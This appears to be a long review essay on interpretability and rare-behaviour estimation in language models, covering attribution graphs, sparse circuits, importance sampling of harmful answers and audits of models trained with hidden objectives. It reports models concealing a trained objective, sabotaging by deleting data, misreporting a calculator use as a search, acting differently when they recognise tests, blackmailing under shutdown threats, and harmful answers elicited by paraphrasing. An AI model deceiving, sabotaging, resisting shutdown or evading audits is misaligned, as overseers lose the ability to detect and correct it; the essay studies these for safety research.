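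The success rate matters most when researchers find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism, and that a search would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 7.7%:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without giving numbers. They say that if they used their present methods on a model and found no problems, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

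### Prompts on which the graphs fail

The failures follow a pattern, which makes them more informative than the success rate. Lindsey and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues describe these main kinds:

| Kind of prompt | Why the graph gives little insight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies from earlier text | The graph does not explain why the model attends to a token | A text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt" |
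| The model chooses between listed answers | The choice also depends on attention | A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended |
| The prompt is unusual or obscure | The dictionary lacks the right features, so error nodes dominate | A garbled request for a program that steals passwords |
| The question is why the model did not do something | The graph shows only active features | The suppression of the "can't answer" features |
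| The prompt or the chain of reasoning is long | The graph becomes too large, and one missing step can break the chain | A long document |
| No single token decides the answer | Each graph explains one token | An explanation several sentences long |

Some of these cases are common, since people routinely use chatbots for long documents, extended answers and obscure subjects. The garbled request is more worrying for safety. Claude refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts deliberately, and a dictionary trained on more typical text is likely to do worst on those prompts.

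Researchers have since made progress on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the comparison between a head's query and key vectors. If both vectors are sums of features, the head's score for an earlier token is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, b_j and v_j are those of a feature at the earlier position, and W is one of the head's matrices. Researchers can rank the pairs by size to see which features made the head attend to a token.

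Kamath and colleagues returned to prompts that the earlier graphs had failed to explain. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads combined two rules of thumb, one for finding any name and one for finding the name of an aunt or uncle. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to options that activated "correct answer" features. Steering those features on the different options confirmed that they influence which letter the model gives.

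This is strong evidence that some of the original failures came from the tool and not from the model. The fix is still partial. The researchers had to change 3 to 10% of the model's heads to disrupt the copying of "Sally", apparently because other heads compensate. Their scores also do not directly explain how different tokens compete for a head's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a different approach but also starts from known cases. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, it locates the features behind two attention mechanisms that earlier studies had demonstrated.

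Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools in May 2025, so more people can now check the method themselves. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps. In a joint review by several organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, contributors report that independent groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia, but they chose their own prompts, so the count is little evidence of how often the method succeeds. Error nodes still often blocked the circuits that mattered. The contributors also point out that each graph records a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

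### A circuit that predicted a failure

A researcher can also make the model easier to understand before looking for circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

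The team is open about its selection, which is fairly extreme. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The team then chose three of the circuits for their "apparent simplicity" and worked out by hand how they function.

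One of the three circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A detector responds to every opening bracket. An attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and a second head treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. An invented example shows where this should go wrong. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the circuit chooses two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15.

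| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Circuit's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

When Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of difficult input on the complete model, including the parts outside the circuit, it made both mistakes. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

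These predictions are better evidence than a tidy diagram because they concerned inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, and they could easily have been wrong. The search for a circuit keeps whatever preserves performance on the task's examples, so good performance on similar examples is partly a product of the search. A diagram that leaves out an important part, or describes one wrongly, could still pass a test on similar examples. Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind when they repeated both names in the Mary and John sentences, though in that case the model still mostly chose the right name.

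The predicted failure on long lists is only modest evidence for the account, because many models do worse on longer inputs for many reasons. Stronger evidence is that the errors followed the strength of the one internal signal that is supposed to represent depth, and that a stray bracket in a comment caused the opposite error. The dense models share the weakness, which suggests but does not establish that they use the same circuit.

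Others have questioned the method for finding these circuits. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main results on three simple language tasks, such as choosing a pronoun that fits a common first name, and gives four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits do not faithfully reflect the model. This evidence casts more doubt on the small circuit sizes than on the bracket predictions, because Gao and colleagues tested those predictions on the whole model.

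It is also unclear how far the approach can scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. In early tests on two of the simple coding tasks, changes to a sparse model's features carried over to a paired dense model, strongly in one task and less so in the other.

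### Whether to start with easy cases

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers can use patterns found in simple models to work out what to look for in larger ones. Critics of circuit research have long doubted this. They argue that people use neural networks precisely for problems whose solutions nobody can write down. If a task has an obvious algorithm, researchers can guess the mechanism and then look for it, but they lose that advantage on the problems that matter.

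They also argue that simple tasks can give a wrong picture of what a model can do. In one critic's test, Alice reminds Bob about Charlie's birthday and mentions that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must predict who Bob then gives a pair to. Crossing out repeated names would leave Alice, because Bob and Charlie are each named twice, but GPT-2 small correctly chose Charlie.

A separate complaint is that researchers cherry-pick their examples. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some will look meaningful by accident, and few papers report how many candidates the researchers considered. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will tend to improve the best results and neglect the average or worst ones.

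*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by John Wentworth, explains how a field can end up under the streetlight even if nobody intends it. In his example, Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob picks an easier problem, produces modest results and gets funding to continue. If 50 researchers start on hard problems with a 10% chance of visible results, and 50 start on easy ones with an 80% chance, about 45 will have something to show, and about 40 of those will have worked on easy problems. Wentworth adds that individuals also flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to begin, and justify this afterwards.

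Wentworth is writing about AI alignment in general, and he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things. His model does not depend on that assumption, and he grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. The model therefore explains why easy cases would dominate the literature, but it does not imply that they are useless.

One defence of studying easy cases is that a method needs testing where people can recognise a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they could measure every feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that covered any sum ending in 5. They suspect that such errors are much worse for features connected with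 refusals, which can't be checked against a complete table of inputs.

This point seems too strong to dismiss, because a method that gives wrong results on addition is unlikely to be more reliable on deception.

Another defence is that description has to come before theory. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare interpretability to biology, where careful records of finches' beaks helped inspire the theory of evolution. On their view, researchers should first look at a model with as few assumptions as possible, then test what they think they have seen with more targeted experiments. The comparison also partly supports the critics, since a naturalist who recorded only the birds that were easy to catch would get a distorted picture of the species.

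In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a change it set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if it involves no analysis of the model's internals. They therefore choose what to study based on what people need to know rather than what a method can explain. Their choice of task can still introduce selection effects, because a task on which progress is easy to measure may be a poor stand-in for the real problem.

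### Scoring explanations on ordinary text

Researchers can test an explanation on text they did not write for the purpose, whatever task they began with. One way to do this is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022. Researchers state which parts of a model matter and which properties of the text each part responds to. They then replace each part's activation with one from another text that has the same relevant properties. If the explanation is right, the replacement should make no difference.

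Take the claim that an induction head attends to "Sally" only because "Aunt" came before it. The researcher can replace the information at "Sally" that the head uses for attention with information from any other text in which the previous word was "Aunt". The usual score is the share of the loss that this procedure recovers:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the replacements come from unrelated texts. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 nats, the explanation recovers half of the difference between L_random and L_model.

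Chan and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a small model with two attention layers, using text from the web. The standard account of these heads recovered only a minority of what they contribute, and a more detailed account that let the heads use more of the preceding text recovered much more. Induction is among the best-understood mechanisms in the field, so this result is a warning about explanations tested only on artificial repeated text. But the researchers still concentrated on tokens where copying was likely to help. Gao and colleagues say they will eventually need some form of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in their own circuits.

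McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried to explain everything that a single attention head in GPT-2 small does on ordinary web text. The head is one of the two negative name movers from the Mary and John circuit, which lower the logit of the correct name. This seems to hurt the model on that task, but the head is useful on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. The head attends to the earlier "love" and makes the model less likely to repeat it.

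To measure how much of the head's work this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression, and compared the damage with that from ablating the head entirely:

share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head ablated)

They measured each change by the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, and the share explained was 76.9%. This is some of the best evidence that a narrow task can lead researchers to a mechanism that matters in general. It also shows why researchers need the wider test, because nobody could have learned the head's main purpose from the Mary and John sentences alone. But the result covers only one of the model's 144 heads, and the unexplained 23.1% could include behaviour that is rare but important.

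Ameisen and colleagues also tested their transcoders and graphs on text from the Pile, excluding its books. They sampled prompts at random, but kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability below 80% (a loss above 0.22 nats), to avoid ones they considered boring. Michaud and colleagues wanted tokens with a single clear mechanism, so they kept only those with a loss below 0.1 nats. Both samples come from the Pile and exclude the model's mistakes, but their ranges of loss don't overlap.

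On these prompts, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's top prediction half of the time, before the researchers added any error nodes. This test is demanding because one mistake in an early layer can spoil the output. For the graphs, the researchers used 260 prompts and measured how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", features accounted for 61% of the influence. With single-layer transcoders, the figure was 37%.

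These scores are easy to calculate on unselected prompts, which makes them useful for comparing methods. They cannot replace the estimate of one prompt in four, because a graph can have few error nodes and still be too complicated to understand. Researchers would learn more by drawing prompts at random, including ones the model gets wrong, and recording whether they understood each graph.

### What reweighting can correct

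A biased sample is not necessarily useless. Opinion pollsters who interview too few young people can give each young person's answer more weight, as long as they know what share of the population is young. Interpretability researchers could do the same with kinds of text. If group g makes up a share W_g of all text, and a method explains a share s_g of the sampled prompts from that group, then:

estimated share explained = Σ_g W_g s_g

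Suppose a team has tested a method on 200 prompts (an invented number), and the model's predictions are confident and correct on most of them.

| Kind of prediction | Share of all text | Prompts tested | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 40% | 160 | 128 (80%) |
| Correct but uncertain | 25% | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Wrong | 30% | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| On text that the team never samples | 5% | 0 | Unknown |

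The raw success rate is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. Weighting the three sampled groups by their share of all text gives 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 50.5%. The last group could add 0 to 5 percentage points, so the true rate would be between 50.5% and 55.5% if the other figures were exact.

They are approximate because the sample contains only 10 wrong predictions. Two successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56% in that group, and this uncertainty alone widens the estimate for the three groups to between about 45% and 61%. Reweighting removes the bias from sampling too few errors, but the team would have to test more errors to get a precise answer.

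Weighting cannot correct for the last group, the prompts that had no chance of entering the sample. Each prompt's weight is 1 divided by its chance of entering, so a prompt with a 1 in 100 chance stands for 100 prompts like it, and one with no chance would need a weight of 1 divided by 0. Every strict filter creates such a group. However many correct predictions researchers examine, they cannot use the results to estimate those for wrong predictions unless they assume that the same mechanisms are at work in both. The comparisons of circuits on right and wrong answers show how risky that assumption can be.

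Some of the necessary weights are easy to get, because researchers can run a model on millions of tokens and count how many predictions are confident, uncertain or wrong without explaining any of them. Estimating what share of behaviour is clear-cut is much harder, because someone has to judge each case.

A random sample can include any kind of text, but it may be very unlikely to include rare kinds. A sample of 260 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs on 1.15% of prompts. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts, the same chance requires a sample of about 3 million. Researchers who care about such a rare behaviour have to look for it or produce it deliberately, and report the results separately from the average.

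## What happens when interpretability is aimed at rare and unwanted behaviours

Researchers who want to explain a very rare behaviour cannot rely on random prompts to produce examples. Some have developed ways to estimate how likely a behaviour is before anyone has seen it. Others train models to misbehave and test whether auditors can discover how the models do so. Both approaches cover cases that random sampling misses, but researchers still have to decide in advance what to look for.

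### How many examples a random sample contains

If a behaviour has probability p each time a model answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in a small fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. But one example is rarely enough to work out a mechanism, because an attribution graph for a single prompt does not show which parts of the computation are typical of the behaviour. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts to find their circuits for the Mary and John task, and collecting 100 examples of a rare behaviour takes about 100/p answers.

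| Probability of the behaviour | Answers for a 95% chance of one example | Answers for 100 examples, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Seeing no examples is weak evidence too. If 10,000 answers contain none, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day, even though a researcher might never come across it.

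### Rare prompts and rare answers

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the model only occasionally responds that way to an ordinary prompt. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. For each request, they took one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

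| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of results depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

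Rare prompts and rare answers need different explanations. A rare trigger can change the model's activations as soon as it appears in the prompt. But when a model answers the same request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, its activations before the first sampled token are identical every time, so they cannot explain why that one attempt went wrong. They can help explain why the model gives harmful continuations a small probability rather than a negligible one, and researchers can study this on any attempt, including one that ends in a refusal.

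### Estimating a probability without waiting for examples

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They used three small transformers of one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python tokens. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens, each of which is the model's top prediction on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The measured rates are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because each appears as the top prediction only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

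Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution p, the researcher draws them from another distribution q that makes the behaviour more common, and corrects for the difference:

probability of behaviour = average over inputs from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the behaviour occurs, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose a behaviour occurs only if three particular tokens appear in a row, each with a probability of 1%. Its true probability is one in a million. If q raises the probability of each token to 80%, the behaviour occurs in 51.2% of samples. Each occurrence then counts as (0.01/0.8)³, or about 0.00000195, so the average over all samples is still one in a million.

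Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. One method adjusts each token's probability separately, using gradients to estimate how much that token would raise the target token's logit. The other moves from input to input by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to such combinations.

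Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. They split each final activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. They combined every part with every remainder, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

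The extrapolation method might be more useful for behaviours that are hard to trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A hidden trigger could be just as hard to find. But the method assumes that the two parts of an activation vary independently, and a model with a deliberate trigger might break that assumption.

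*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* scores an estimate q̂ of a true probability p by a formula that punishes underestimates more:

loss = p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1

The loss formula penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the choice of loss formula can change which method looks best. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events, which helps it under this formula.

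Their own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. A one-in-a-million probability, for example, is the product of six one-in-ten steps. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them, and measures how many reach the next level. When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, the method did better than extrapolation in the one- and four-layer models and about equally well in the two-layer model. A safety auditor might still prefer the method that overestimates.

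Parulekar and Liu keep the variations realistic by fitting a distribution to the model's typical activations. This brings back a form of the streetlight problem, because a rare behaviour may depend on activations that ordinary inputs rarely produce. The studies also covered only tiny models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the more worrying behaviours involve long outputs or actions.

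### Making rare answers more common

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering vector built from safe and unsafe examples. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. An answer with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 100 under the steered model counts as 0.0001 of an example.

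The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the researchers could not check the method directly on the rarest cases.

For harmful requests, the steering vector represented refusal. This direction was found from easily collected examples but also led to rare harmful answers, which is some evidence that such answers often occur when an ordinary refusal mechanism is weak. But importance sampling corrects for differences between the two models, so it can give the right probability even if they produce the answer by different mechanisms.

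Rewording a request greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, without trying to get around the refusal. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. This is bad for safety but useful for research, because a behaviour too rare to study with one wording may be common with another. Researchers would still have to check that the mechanism is the same with both wordings.

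Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without steering it. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at regular points to group similar ones. It then duplicates unfinished answers from small groups and removes some from large groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if a group of two unfinished answers with a weight of 0.001 each is expanded to 100 copies, every copy gets a weight of 0.00002.

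Researchers estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters would continue a children's story with toxic text. About a million ordinary samples included only 13 toxic continuations, giving a probability of 0.00124%. The best method grouped unfinished stories by their activations at first and by a toxicity score later. The researchers estimated that it was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random groups were worse still. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about which stories will become toxic before the text makes it obvious. Even with the best method, the standard deviation of the estimates across runs was larger than the probability itself.

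Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of the behaviour after sampling. On another story, they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the existing samples. Two methods that had learned to target the original definition underestimated the probability by about 60%, while the weighted method's errors were between 1% and 14%. A method that concentrates on known examples of a rare behaviour can therefore miss closely related ones.

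### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than any test. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest one in n prompts, they assume that for large n:

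−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in n reduces −ln Q(n) by a third:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method mainly on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

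Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because calculating it takes only a single run of the model. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate. The researchers also forecast power-seeking and similar choices on multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

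The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that risk keeps rising smoothly beyond the test. Both assumptions would fail for a sleeper agent whose trigger is absent from the test, because the risk would jump from negligible to near-certain. The method is more useful for finding the upper end of a continuous range, and researchers could sensibly start looking for a mechanism in its ten riskiest prompts.

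Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how likely rare behaviours are without access to a model's internals. They generate artificial prompts by choosing tokens close to random points in another model's embedding space, then adjust the points step by step to get more extreme answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they produced extremely long answers and estimated their probability. They warn that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

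### Misbehaviour in real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts against what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

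Researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing test prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the test prompts did so in 7. The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model.

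The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in how replies were generated. In 300,000 replies, there would be about 106 examples at the real rate, which is enough for a typical circuit study, but about five at the predicted rate.

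Williams and colleagues say their audit would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The graders read the models' replies and written reasoning, not their activations, so the study gives interpretability researchers examples of the behaviour but doesn't explain it. A simulation of a million conversations would also have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

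Prompts that researchers write to provoke misbehaviour can also be easier for a model to identify as tests than real conversations are. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulation. In its reasoning, the model treated the situation as a possible evaluation 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a test, researchers could mistake the mechanism behind its behaviour in tests for the one behind its behaviour in deployment.

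### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can get as many examples of a rare behaviour as they like by training it into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective concerning reward models. Developers train reward models to imitate human judgements, then use them to score a chatbot's answers during training.

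The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and dislike answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt. This suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

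Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model and its training data all discovered the objective after finding the documents about the biases. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not succeed. The fastest team found the documents using sparse autoencoder latents that were highly active on them, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search based on text embeddings could also have found them. Other uses of sparse autoencoders did better than this search.

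The audit is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective under favourable conditions. But the training data stated the biases explicitly, which Marks and colleagues say may have made the task unrealistically easy. They expect some auditing methods to work less well when a behaviour comes from more diffuse influences in training.

Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the model's habits with attribution graphs. They found features for reward-model biases that were active throughout the user–assistant format, even in conversations unrelated to reward models. Suppressing these features weakened some of the habits, but adding chocolate seemed to depend mostly on other pathways. So a single set of features did not account for everything the objective produced, even in a model with one deliberately trained objective.

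This model is a poor substitute for one that rarely misbehaves. It showed some of its habits in most relevant conversations, such as when it wrote poems, so researchers could easily find examples. The features were also common. In a later open version of the experiment, Anthropic researchers found a feature related to exploiting reward-model biases, but were unsure whether finding it would have helped an audit.

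Training can also leave traces that a naturally occurring behaviour would lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper on models trained for such experiments, compares their activations before and after training on a narrow set of examples. The difference reveals the subject of the training even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it produce text that resembled the training examples. Mixing in ordinary text during training largely removed the effect. An auditing tool may therefore do well on a deliberately altered model by detecting the recent training rather than the hidden behaviour.

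Two later projects address some of these problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on more than a single case. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, and then used them in another blind audit. The models did this during the company's internal use but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who tested only everyday prompts from other users would see little of it. This makes the sabotage more like a rare behaviour, but the models were not trained to hide it or evade the audit.

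### Using a probe to collect examples

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect things like deception or harmful intent. It takes so little compute that researchers can run it on every answer, which makes it a natural tool for finding rare behaviours.

Suppose that 100 of 100 million answers are deceptive, and that a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag 95 deceptive answers and about a million honest ones. The probe would be nearly useless as an alarm, but it would make deceptive examples much easier to collect, because about one in 10,500 flagged answers would be deceptive, compared with one in a million among all answers.

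The probe could become another filter. If researchers train it on obvious lies and it misses most half-truths, the collection will contain mostly obvious lies, and so will any circuit study based on it. Researchers could not detect this by measuring the probe's accuracy on obvious lies. They would have to test it on subtle cases found in some other way and check a random sample of the answers it did not flag. If deception is as rare as in this example, even the random sample would contain very few deceptive answers.

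Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent did better than its sparse autoencoders, but the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. Liu and colleagues needed less of this knowledge at first, because they grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations without labelling any as toxic. They still needed a toxicity score later to decide which stories were toxic.

### Why one transcript can mislead

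When a model does something alarming in deployment, investigators may have only one transcript. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that, if the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, they should generate many alternative versions of that reasoning from the same point instead of assuming that the stated reason caused the action.

Suppose a model's reasoning includes a sentence about avoiding shutdown, and the model then threatens someone. Investigators can test the sentence's influence by having the model continue many times with the original sentence and many times with a replacement. In an invented example with 100 runs of each, if the model makes the threat 60 times with the original and 57 times with the replacement, the sentence had little influence, but if the second figure is 10, it had a large influence. *Thought Branches* reports that statements about self-preservation had only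 a small effect on whether models resorted to blackmail in artificial scenarios.

Deleting a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can generate similar content a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly to keep that content from returning. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

Resampling also helps distinguish a rare answer from a rare prompt. If a model repeats the alarming action in half of 1,000 new attempts, the investigators have found a prompt that often produces it and can collect hundreds of examples. If it never repeats the action, the original answer was probably an unlikely draw, and the investigators would need importance sampling or a similar method to get more examples.

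### Whether rare behaviours use common mechanisms

Rare, dangerous behaviours would be much easier for interpretability researchers to study if they reused common mechanisms, and there is some evidence that they do. Makou and colleagues found that models copy rare and common tokens by interchangeable routes, and Angell and colleagues elicited rare harmful answers by weakening an ordinary refusal mechanism. The large effect of paraphrases also suggests that prompts with very different risks may draw on the same capacity for harm.

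Other evidence is less encouraging. Error nodes hid the source of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a garbled request. The hidden-objective model added chocolate largely through pathways other than the features that researchers had linked to its objective. An estimate based on ordinary activations may also be badly wrong if a trigger causes the model to work in a way that it never does on ordinary text.

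A dangerous behaviour may well combine common and rare mechanisms. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code would probably use much of the same machinery as a model that writes secure code, but the part that detects its trigger could be active on almost no other text. Researchers with existing tools might then be able to explain how the model writes insecure code once they have an example, but fail to predict when it will do so. Predicting this is often more urgent for safety than explaining how the code is written.

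Researchers could test for reuse with the paraphrased requests. They could take a wording that often produces a harmful answer, find the mechanism that makes that answer more likely, and check whether changing the mechanism has the expected effect on a wording that almost never produces one. If it has that effect, common examples can stand in for rare ones in at least some cases. If not, researchers will need examples of the rare case itself, and relying on a circuit found from the common wording would falsely reassure them. The test would not reveal a hidden trigger that appears in neither wording.
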